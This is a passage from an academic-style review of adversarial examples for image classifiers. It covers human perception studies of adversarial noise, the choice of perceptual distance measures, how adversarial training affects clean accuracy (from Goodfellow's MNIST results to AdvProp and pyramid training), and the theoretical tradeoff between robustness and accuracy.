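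Redgrave and Czajka concluded that faint noise is more dangerous than strong noise when human operators work alongside a model. If a model mislabels a visibly grainy picture, the operator can see a likely cause and correct the mistake, but when the picture looks normal, the failure has no obvious explanation. This is a good reason to test models at small values of ε, though it applies only if someone looks at the picture before the system acts.

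### Flat areas and busy areas

Noise of the same strength can be obvious in one part of a picture and invisible in another. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) noticed that attacks leave visible patterns in smooth areas, such as a plain wall or clear sky, and tested whether keeping the noise out of those areas would hide it.

One attack modifies the basic iterative method, which applies FGSM repeatedly, so that it changes only the busy parts of a picture. For each pixel, it calculates the entropy of the surrounding grey values, which is low where the values are similar and high where they are mixed. It leaves pixels with low entropy unchanged. Because it has fewer pixels to work with, it usually needs more steps and changes each remaining pixel more.

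Göpfert and colleagues attacked 80 ImageNet photographs in both ways, using Inception v3, a network whose standard input is 299 × 299 pixels. They set no effective limit on the total change and continued until the network assigned at least 99% probability to the chosen wrong label. Then 35 people saw each original paired with an identical copy, with the ordinary attacked version and with the hidden attacked version. They had five seconds to look at each pair and as long as they liked to answer "identical" or "different".

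Participants almost always recognized identical pictures as identical, which makes their other answers easier to trust. They called the ordinary attack "different" and the hidden attack "identical", each significantly more than half of the time. The difference between the two attacks was very large, at 2.29 standard deviations. Göpfert and colleagues' own tests also showed that participants called hidden-attack pairs identical less often than truly identical ones, so people did catch some of the changes. Their claim that people do not perceive the hidden attack as differing from the original therefore goes too far.

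Requiring 99% certainty makes this a test of unusually strong attacks, because changing the label alone takes less noise. But the result does explain a weakness of FGSM, which applies the same cap to every pixel and so puts as much noise into an empty sky as into a tree. People are more likely to see the noise in the sky.

Luo and colleagues compared FGSM with the slower optimisation method that Szegedy's group used in 2013. The optimisation method concentrated its noise on the main object instead of covering the whole picture. They estimated that the largest single change in this noise could reach about 100/255 before the noise became visible, compared with 15/255 for FGSM. The threshold for the average change per pixel was about 15/255 for both methods.

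### Noise that changes people's choices

Under some conditions, noise affects what people think they see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* describes an experiment in which 38 people chose between two labels, such as cat and dog, for photographs shown for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns, lasting 20 milliseconds each, followed each photograph to cut short any further processing. Participants then had more than two seconds to answer.

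The noise came from an iterative attack on ten networks at once. The researchers added a layer to each network that blurred the picture towards its edges, as human vision does, so that the attack would rely on details that people could also see. They deliberately made the noise strong enough to notice, with ε at 32/255. The experiment is therefore evidence about how visible noise affects a hurried viewer, and does not show that invisible noise can mislead people.

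Any noise might cause mistakes by making a picture harder to see. To test this, the researchers turned the same noise upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength and texture but destroyed its match with the picture. On average, people made more mistakes with the noise the right way up. The difference was significant for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage (p < 0.001), but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). In two networks that were not used to make the noise, the upside-down version changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

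In another test, neither of the two available answers was right. Participants might see an aeroplane, with noise at 40/255 designed to make networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. If the noise had only degraded the picture, they would have chosen the intended label half of the time. They chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs of animals or vegetables, so the noise pushed people towards the same label as the networks.

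Statistical significance does not measure how strongly the noise influenced people's answers. In one published example, four of the six people who glimpsed an altered picture of a spider called it a snake, compared with one of the four who saw the clean version. The researchers chose this picture because people often got it wrong, so it is an extreme case, and the samples are tiny. They also judged that the noise would generally not change the label someone would give with unlimited time.

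Harding and colleagues criticised the experiment for cutting off most of the thinking people normally do about a picture, and for offering only two labels. Their own participants had unlimited time and could name any digit. These participants rated FGSM digits as more similar to the network's wrong answer than JSMA digits were, which may be a sign of a similar push. But heavy noise could make any two digits look more alike by weakening the contrast, and Harding and colleagues did not include a version with the noise flipped upside down to rule this out.

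## Whether a formula can stand in for the human eye

Studies with observers take time and money, so researchers usually use a formula to decide whether noise counts as small. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 32 recent attack papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

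### The same value for every just noticeable change

Adding a pattern of changes v to a picture x₀ at increasing strengths a gives a series of pictures x₀ + a·v, where v has one entry per pixel value. Psychologists use the term just noticeable difference (JND) for the lowest strength at which an average observer reports a difference from the original.

A formula d that matches human vision must give the same distance for every pattern when the change first becomes visible, whether the pattern is grain over the whole picture, a few bright dots or a faint grey box. A researcher could then pick one limit and know that any picture below it looks unchanged.

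If the distances differ, any single limit rules out some pictures that look exactly like the original, so a defender who tests only within the limit is unprepared for them. It also lets in pictures with obvious noise, so the defender wastes effort on attacks that a human inspector would catch.

### Three alternatives to pixel norms

The structural similarity index (SSIM) came out of work on image compression. It compares two pictures patch by patch, using the mean brightness μ of each patch, its standard deviation σ, and the covariance σ₁₂ between the two patches:

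SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2σ₁σ₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)] × [(σ₁₂ + C₃)/(σ₁σ₂ + C₃)]

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure, and the small constants C prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. The score for a whole picture is the average over its patches, and 1 − SSIM serves as a distance.

Unlike a pixel norm, SSIM takes the surroundings into account. Suppose FGSM moves half the pixels in a patch up by 4/255 and half down. With the usual constants, the score falls to about 0.79 if the patch is perfectly flat sky, but only to about 0.997 if it is foliage with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the 0–1 scale. This fits Göpfert and colleagues' finding that people notice noise more easily in smooth areas.

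Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a histogram, like a row of piles of earth, and calculates the least work needed to turn one row into the other. The work is the sum of γ(a, b) × |a − b| over all moves, where γ(a, b) is the amount moved from value a to value b. The one-dimensional form that Sen and colleagues used ignores pixel positions, so two pictures with the same values in different places have a distance of zero.

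Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network. Both pictures go through an image classifier, and the formula compares the network's internal activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the activations to length 1. It then divides them by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The distance is the Euclidean length of the difference:

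d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original version of LPIPS weights a network's activations to fit a set of human judgements. Goodfellow and colleagues' objection to measuring visual similarity with network features applies to LPIPS too, though its seriousness depends partly on whether the attacker targeted the network that LPIPS uses to compute distance.

### Thresholds along ten directions

Sen and colleagues measured the just noticeable difference directly. They used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square with 268,203 colour values. Two of their ten patterns came from attacking the Inception v3 network with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative relative of FGSM. They made the other eight by hand, shifting a chosen set of values towards the middle of the brightness range by equal amounts. Two of these each changed a single red value.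 The others changed 288 scattered red values, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, 288 red values around the animal's eyes, a box of 8 × 12 pixels, a box of 101 × 101 pixels, or the entire picture.

Participants started from the original picture and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the pattern one step at a time, and they could also step back. They submitted the picture when it first looked different, or gave up if they saw nothing at a change of 128/255, the maximum for the handmade patterns. Four extra trials, in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20, caught people who were clicking through. Of 68 recruits from Mechanical Turk, 42 passed all four.

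The average participant began to notice the FGSM noise on the panda at 4/255, half the limit of 8/255 that researchers commonly use, and the small box on the cat at 35/255. Inception v3 began to call the cat a lynx at 20/255, so from 20/255 to 34/255 the box fooled the network and the average participant missed it. A defender who considers only changes up to 8/255 would never test for this.

Sen and colleagues scored each formula by dividing the largest distance it gives at any threshold by the smallest. They called this ratio the condition number κ, which is 1 for a perfect formula. These are their estimates from median thresholds, excluding trials in which people gave up. L3 is the Lp norm with p = 3.

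| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | about 49,600 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L∞ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Last hidden layer of Inception v3 (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The paper gives 499,559 for the macaw under L1, but the L2 and L3 figures for the same picture imply about 49,600, so the printed number probably has an extra digit.

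Even the best of these measures is far from 1. But the very large figures for L1 come from an extreme comparison between a change to all 268,203 values and a change to one. Earth mover's distance does about as badly because most of these patterns barely alter the order of the pixel values, and in that case it equals L1 divided by the number of values. SSIM probably does worse because it averages over patches, and one altered pixel affects only the few patches that contain it.

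The table also leaves out trials in which people gave up. They gave up in about half of the trials with a single red value, so the table makes such a change look easier to notice than it was. Counting the omitted trials would lower κ for L1, L2 and L3 and raise it for L∞. When Sen and colleagues used the first quartile instead, which let them keep these trials, κ ranged from 5.7 to 20.3 for L3 and from 17.1 to 24.2 for L∞.

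An earlier version of the paper, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), compares how widely each measure's values spread across all the submitted pictures, and L3 does best there too. It also argues against all pixel norms. Changing the 288 scattered red values or the 288 around the eyes by the same amount gives the same result in any pixel norm. Yet in the cat picture, people noticed the scattered changes at a median strength of 62/255 and the changes around the eyes at 37/255. No pixel norm can account for that gap, because norms don't depend on where the changes are.

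The panda image was another counterexample. People noticed changes within the large box at 6/255, but noticed changes to the whole picture only at 9.5/255, even though changing more pixels by the same amount cannot lower a norm. Sen and colleagues guessed that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

### What scattered dots suggest about JSMA

None of the ten patterns came from JSMA. The scattered dots are the closest substitute because they are also sparse. The table below compares the dots with FGSM at the panda's median thresholds. The L2 and L3 figures for FGSM assume that every altered value moved by 4.

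| Noise on the panda when people first noticed it | L∞ | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 1,068,581 | about 2,070 | about 258 |
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |

Under L1, people apparently tolerated 120 times as much FGSM noise as coloured dots. Under L∞, they tolerated about eight times as much change in a coloured dot as in FGSM noise. Under L3, all three thresholds were within a factor of two. L3 would therefore be the fairest of these norms for comparing an FGSM image with a sparse one, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single panda image, and very few papers in this literature report L3.

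The coloured dots covered about 0.1% of the panda and became noticeable at 31/255, roughly an eighth of the full brightness range. On digits, JSMA changed a much larger share of the pixels, and by much more. Noise like that on a photograph would very probably be far above the threshold. This comparison calls for caution because JSMA chooses its pixels instead of scattering them at random, and the position of a change matters, as it did with the cat's eyes. A very sparse attack might also escape notice, since people missed a single red value about half the time even at 128/255.

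### Studies in which formulas did well

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) judged LPIPS much more favourably. They showed people on Mechanical Turk an ImageNet photograph and an altered copy, in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They used seven attacks, each at three strengths, including some that add noise and others that warp or recolour the picture. Participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, and called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

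For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the share of pairs that people called different with the average LPIPS distance. The correlation was 0.94 when the distances came from AlexNet, an image network from 2012. They used the version of LPIPS without weights fitted to human judgements, so that fitting cannot explain the result. Even a network with random weights gave distances that matched people's answers better than L2 did.

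In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks, including FGSM, at five strengths each. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, eighteen people saw each of the 360 results beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Fezza and colleagues then compared fifteen image-fidelity metrics and three pixel norms with the average ratings.

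| Measure | Linear correlation with ratings | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD, which uses different calculations for faint and obvious damage, came first by both criteria. Fezza and colleagues concluded that pixel norms are unsuitable and that fidelity metrics are a solid replacement. Their results support this for L∞ but hardly for L2. By rank, L2 was behind only MAD and tied with PSNR, because PSNR is the L2 distance on a logarithmic scale when all the pictures are the same size. L2's lower linear correlation therefore reflects how well a fitted curve suited the scale, and PSNR models human vision no better than L2 does.

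L∞ probably did badly because some of the attacks, such as the optimisation method that Luo and colleagues compared with FGSM, make large changes to a few pixels while keeping the total change small. L∞ is a reasonable way to compare FGSM images with each other, but a poor way to compare FGSM with other attacks.

### Why a high correlation and a large κ can both be right

A correlation measures how closely a formula follows human answers across a whole collection, while κ depends only on the two patterns where the formula does worst. The collections also differed. In Fezza and colleagues' study, the noise ranged from invisible to very annoying, and almost any quantity that grows with noise will correlate with ratings over such a range. L0, which ignores how much each pixel changed, still reached a rank correlation of 0.915. Sen and colleagues held visibility fixed at the threshold and varied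 the pattern, which is a much harder test.

Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 is between averages over many pictures. It indicates that LPIPS can identify which attacks people notice most, but doesn't establish that it can predict whether people will notice the noise in a particular picture. Laidlaw and colleagues also designed two attacks that stay within a chosen LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed one of them in 9% of pairs and the other in 27%. Part of the gap may arise because one attack came closer to the limit, but the limit alone clearly did not determine how visible the noise was.

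The poor result for network features in Sen and colleagues' table does not carry over to LPIPS, which they did not test. They used only the last hidden layer of Inception v3, the network that FGSM and PGD had attacked. An attack changes a network's output by changing those late features, so the distance was bound to be large for attack noise. At the macaw's threshold, the distance was 13.6 for PGD and 1.8 for scattered red dots. LPIPS uses many layers, and the attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' study did not target AlexNet. None of these studies measured LPIPS or MAD on a single altered pixel or a small grey box, so the κ of both measures on Sen's patterns is unknown.

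The threshold at which people notice a perturbation also depends on the viewing task. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants called 11% of pairs different when the L∞ limit was 4/255, and 39% at 8/255. Sen's participants noticed FGSM on the panda at 4/255, but they could switch back and forth between versions for as long as they liked. Even a perfect formula would therefore need a separate limit for each viewing task.

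### Equal distances and different content

Formulas can also fail on the easier question of whether people still recognise what a picture shows. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label pictures. Each group saw one of three kinds: unaltered pictures, ordinary adversarial examples, or pictures at a similar distance from the originals but designed to mislead people as well as the network.

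| Distance limited by | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (digits, 4–5% of pixels on average) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (small colour pictures) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (small colour pictures) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ordinary attack in the first row was JSMA. People read its digits as accurately as clean ones, which agrees with the earlier Mechanical Turk studies. For the misleading digits, a member of the team edited the originals by hand, changing as few pixels as possible until both the network and a person would classify the image as another digit. These edits changed 4.48% of pixels on average, slightly less than JSMA's 4.90%. So limiting the number of changed pixels does not guarantee a readable digit, and JSMA's digits stay readable because of which pixels it changes.

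Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, made a similar point with unaltered digits. Leaving out the 1s, he looked for pairs of MNIST digits from different classes that lie unusually close together. One 3 and one 7 differ in only 63 pixels, while JSMA was allowed to change 112. A 7 and a 9 have an L1 distance of 19.9, about a tenth of the distance between a digit and its FGSM copy at ε = 0.25. Such pairs still have an L∞ distance of almost 1, so Goodfellow preferred L∞. He wanted to find a region in which the label is sure to stay the same, and a norm can be useful for that even if it is a poor measure of visibility.

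SSIM did better in Sharif and colleagues' experiments than its κ might suggest. In the L2 and L∞ rows, the two kinds of altered picture differed mainly in SSIM, which they had steered high for one and low for the other. The high-SSIM pictures were much easier to recognise, so SSIM reflected a difference that the norms did not. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) likewise reports that SSIM is good at detecting pictures that an attack has completely ruined.

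But Sharif and colleagues also found that SSIM can be a very poor measure of how similar two pictures look to people. A portrait of Judi Dench with the actor Daniel Craig's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the original, while the original with some uniform noise added scored only 0.87. A slightly shifted and rotated picture of a horse scored 0.36, though anyone would recognise it as the same horse. They recommended that researchers test altered pictures on people as well as with metrics.

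*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) uses human judgments to guide the attack. In each round, a participant sees the original image with up to 20 altered versions and picks the five that look closest to it, and the search uses those five to build the next batch. Twenty participants largely agreed with one another. On average, their picks differed from the five closest by L1 distance by more than one image.

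## The case that training on noisy examples keeps or raises clean accuracy

A network overfits when it learns quirks of its training pictures that do not carry over to new ones. Regularisation is any technique that discourages this, and one of the most common is to train on altered copies of the pictures, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Goodfellow and colleagues saw adversarial training as an unusual technique of this kind. A shifted digit resembles pictures the network will be given later. FGSM noise hardly ever occurs naturally, but it exposes mistakes in how the network separates the classes.

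Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, gave a reason why training on noisy examples should improve accuracy on clean pictures. Many test pictures probably lie close to a training picture of the same class, so a network that gives the right label throughout a small neighbourhood of each training picture should label more test pictures correctly.

### What the noise adds to the loss

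In logistic regression, we can see exactly what adversarial training changes. The two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the model's score is w·x + b. The ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The quantity y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. It is large when the model is confidently right, which makes the loss close to zero.

The worst perturbation that FGSM's cap allows lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst-case picture therefore means minimising

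ζ(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)

The four-pixel model with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) has ‖w‖₁ = 8, so an attack with ε = 0.1 shifts its score by 0.8. The picture that scored 0.5 has the correct label A (y = +1), and the attack raises its loss from ζ(−0.5) = 0.47 to ζ(0.3) = 0.85. The picture (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 5, and if A is its correct label too, its loss rises only from 0.007 to 0.015, because ζ is almost flat at that score. Most of the pressure to shrink the weights therefore comes from pictures that the model gets wrong or only just gets right.

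L1 weight decay, an older form of regularisation, adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss outside ζ. With a multiple of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.8 for both pictures, however confident the toy model was. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully on FGSM images with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed normal training but did not improve test accuracy.

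The penalty does not always fade. If a model is too simple to classify its training pictures confidently, adversarial training makes its fit even worse. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore considered the method clearly useful only for models with enough capacity to learn to resist the noise.

Their printed formula, ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), is correct only for y = +1. For y = −1, the penalty has the wrong sign and lowers the loss. For example, a picture with label B (y = −1) and a score of −0.5 would have a loss of 0.24, less than its clean loss of 0.47, so training would favor large weights. The error probably comes from their remark that the gradient has the sign −sign(w), which is true only for y = +1. The error should not affect their results for deep networks, where FGSM uses the gradient from backpropagation instead of this formula.

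### Results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on an equal mix of clean digits and FGSM digits at ε = 0.25, which visibly mottles the background. All the networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting.

| Maxout network | Error on clean test digits |
|---|---|
| 240 units per layer, ordinary training | 0.94% |
| Same design, adversarial training | 0.84% |
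| 1,600 units per layer, ordinary training | 1.14% |
| 1,600 units per layer, adversarial training (mean of five runs) | 0.782% |

The first improvement is ten digits out of the 10,000 in the test set, and two equally good networks could easily differ by that much. The second, about 36 digits, is more convincing. Four of the five runs had an error of 0.77% and the fifth 0.83%, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky run.

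But 1.14% is a weak baseline, because the larger network overfitted under ordinary training and did worse than the smaller one, which left more for a regulariser to correct. Compared with the best ordinary network in the table, the gain is about 16 fewer misclassified digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for stopping training, using the error on adversarial validation images because the error on clean ones had levelled off. They acknowledged that 0.782% was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% previously reached by pretraining a network and fine-tuning it with dropout.

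Adversarial training roughly matched the best regularisation of its day on this task and also made the network somewhat more robust. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence on the images it misclassified was 81.4%.

To test whether any kind of noise would work, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise. For one network, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. For the other, they changed each pixel by a random amount up to ε. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, about the same rate as the network trained without noise.

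Random pixel changes mostly cancel out in their effect on a model's score. If a linear model has 784 weights of equal size, a random pattern of ±ε typically moves its score 1/28 as much as the worst-case pattern does. Training on random noise therefore gives the network few difficult inputs, although the images may look just as noisy to a person.

Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote in their summary that random noise failed to reproduce the regularising effect. Their figures show that random noise did not make the networks robust to FGSM, but include no clean error for either network, so they don't show how much the noise helped or hurt on ordinary digits.

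On MNIST, it is unusually easy to make a network robust without losing accuracy. The network can learn to count every pixel above 0.5 as ink, which removes noise of 0.25 and loses almost no information about the digit. Noise of 0.25 could turn two digits into the same picture only if they were within 0.5 of each other in L∞, and even the close pairs that Goodfellow found in 2018 are almost 1 apart. The network therefore never has to give one picture two labels during training.

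### Training only on altered pictures

Shaham and colleagues left clean pictures out of the weight updates altogether. They used robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that still work when the data change in the worst permitted way. The network minimises

Σᵢ max J(x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)

where each x̃ᵢ may be any picture within a set distance of training picture xᵢ. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so each update takes one step towards it. If the limit is on L∞, that step is FGSM. If the limit is on L2, the step follows the gradient itself, and under L1 it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry. The L1 version is the closest of the three to JSMA, although it changes far fewer pixels.

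| Training | Clean accuracy, MNIST | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 90.79% |
| L1 noise | 99.16% | 91.11% |
| L2 noise | 99.28% | 91.04% |
| L∞ noise (FGSM) | 99.33% | 91.36% |

Every adversarially trained network beat its baseline, and FGSM training did best on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 result matters more because the argument about ink does not apply to colour photographs. However, Shaham and colleagues gave no error bars. They also did not report the size of the training noise, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether a person would have seen it.

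They had also switched off random mirroring of the images in the CIFAR-10 baseline. The public network they adapted had an advertised accuracy of 92.45%, higher than any of their own networks achieved. FGSM training may therefore have partly made up for the regularisation they had removed.

### Separate statistics for clean and altered pictures

Earlier researchers had found that mixing adversarial examples into ImageNet training lowered clean accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that batch normalisation was largely responsible. This layer subtracts each internal feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the small batch of pictures in the current training step. Adversarial pictures produce features with different means and spreads from clean ones, so the statistics of a mixed batch fit neither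 the clean pictures nor the adversarial ones.

Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers for adversarial examples. In each training step, AdvProp attacks a batch of clean pictures through the auxiliary layers to produce altered copies. The clean batch then passes through the main normalisation layers and the altered batch through the auxiliary ones, with all other weights shared. The update minimises the sum of the two losses. After training, the network classifies pictures using only the main layers.

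In the clearest test, Xie and colleagues used four ResNets of different sizes to compare AdvProp with training on a mixture of clean and noisy pictures that used one set of normalization statistics for both. Both methods used a five-step attack to make the noise, with ε at 4/255.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
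| Mixture with shared statistics | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| AdvProp | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

With separate statistics, all four networks gained clean accuracy instead of losing it. This is strong evidence that at least part of the usual loss comes from how a network processes the mix of clean and adversarial examples, and that adversarial examples need not damage what it learns about clean pictures.

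AdvProp also raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then the best ImageNet network trained without extra data, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of the larger B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. But B7 reached 85.1% with shared statistics as well, so separate layers explain little of its gain. Xie and colleagues thought this was because large networks can learn clean and noisy pictures together, and because their noise was weaker than the 16/255 of earlier studies. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since the large ResNet-200 still lost accuracy with shared statistics, and they suggested that the network's architecture matters too.

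They tried four noise levels and reported the best for each network, which overstates small gains. EfficientNet-B3, for example, scored 81.8% or 81.9% against a baseline of 81.7%. Reporting the best level barely affects the result for B7, which scored at least 85.0% at every level. The smallest network did best with noise at 1/255, and B7 did best at 4/255.

Judging by the surveys on photographs, people would almost always miss the weaker noise and would notice the stronger noise about half of the time. AdvProp's results therefore support training on faint noise, but they are little evidence about training on noise as heavy as that on the 2014 digits.

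AdvProp also had a different purpose. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, distinguishes it from ordinary adversarial training, which usually lowers clean accuracy to gain robustness. The survey also lists gains from adversarial examples in semi-supervised learning, where many training pictures have no labels, and in models that answer questions about pictures. Training on adversarial examples can benefit a network without making it hard to attack.

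### The cost of the extra accuracy

AdvProp with a five-step attack takes about seven times as much computing as ordinary training: five passes to make each altered picture, one to train on it and one to train on the original. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to eliminate this extra computing. They first replaced the five-step attack with FGSM from a random starting point, which reduced the computing to three times that of ordinary training. ResNet-50's accuracy was 77.5% with FGSM, compared with 77.0% with the stronger five-step attack and 76.2% with ordinary training.

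They then attacked only a fifth of the pictures, reused gradients between the attack and the weight update, and shortened training until it took the same compute as training an ordinary network. With that much compute, ResNet-50 reached 76.5%. ResNet-152 also gained 0.3 points, but ResNet-101 gained nothing. Plain FGSM gave almost the same accuracy as an attack with a random start, 76.46% against 76.53%.

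When Mei and colleagues added this method to Mixup and CutMix, two other regularisers that combine pictures, clean accuracy stayed about the same, but accuracy on corrupted and stylised pictures still improved. This is what one would expect if Mixup and CutMix had already dealt with most of the overfitting.

### Noise at several scales

Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp does not directly apply to them. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022), in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, changed the noise instead. Their attack shifts single pixels by up to 6/255, blocks of 16 × 16 pixels by up to 60/255, and blocks of 32 × 32 by up to 120/255. Block shifts near these limits would be easy to see. They can substantially alter a picture's brightness or colour without destroying the object, much as a change of lighting does.

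They also reported clean accuracy for random noise, which the 2014 controls lacked.

| Training of ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with strong augmentation | 79.92% |
| Random noise on single pixels | 79.72% |
| Random noise at several scales | 80.06% |
| Adversarial noise on single pixels, ε = 4/255 | 80.42% |
| Adversarial noise at several scales | 81.71% |

Random noise changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, while adversarial noise at several scales raised it by 1.79, so the benefit came mainly from choosing the noise to work against the network. The form of the noise also mattered, because stronger attacks on individual pixels eventually lowered clean accuracy. Herrmann and colleagues also applied dropout in the same way to each clean picture and its altered copy, and said they were not trying to make the network resist attacks.

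Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, reduced the computation by learning one multi-scale adversarial pattern for the whole dataset instead of a new one for each image. They tested it on a smaller transformer with weak and strong data augmentation. With weak augmentation, the pattern raised accuracy from 72.90% to 74.87%. With strong augmentation, it raised accuracy from 79.85% to 80.28% at best. Strong augmentation alone therefore added about seven points, and the pattern added less than half a point more.

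Training with a one-step attack on each picture raised clean accuracy by 0.62 points with weak augmentation but lowered it by 0.38 points with strong augmentation. Conclusions about FGSM-style training can therefore depend on how well the baseline is regularised. This dependence is also the main weakness of the early MNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

When Chiang and colleagues left clean pictures out of the loss, their network scored 78.08%, well below its baseline. Without the larger blocks, the shared pattern slightly lowered accuracy at every strength they reported. They had no separate validation set and chose their settings using the test pictures, though a second test collection gave a similar gain.

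*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) extends the case from pictures to sound, testing two networks that identify birds from recordings. Their baseline scores on unaltered validation recordings were 0.47 and 0.49 out of a perfect 1, and adversarial training improved both substantially. The researchers used the same recordings to choose the noise strength, so the gain may look somewhat larger than it is.

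Such gains are exceptions. Zhou and Pei (2025) wrote in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* that adversarial training usually makes networks generalise less well, partly because the networks struggle to learn certain features from altered examples. They found that making fuller use of clean training can reduce this loss.

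## The case that robustness costs clean accuracy

The largest gains in clean accuracy came from methods that used altered pictures as extra training data, without trying to make the network withstand attacks. When researchers train for robustness, clean accuracy usually falls. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under a specified attack. Researchers disagree about whether raising it must lower clean accuracy or whether current training methods cause the drop.

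### One strong signal and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

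Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But when a classifier averages all 10,000, the random parts mostly cancel. The average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. If p = 0.95, the strong feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

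Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, the mean it would have if the label were reversed. FGSM would take the same step against a classifier that averages the weak features. The sign of that average is now wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

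Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 0.95/0.05 = 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

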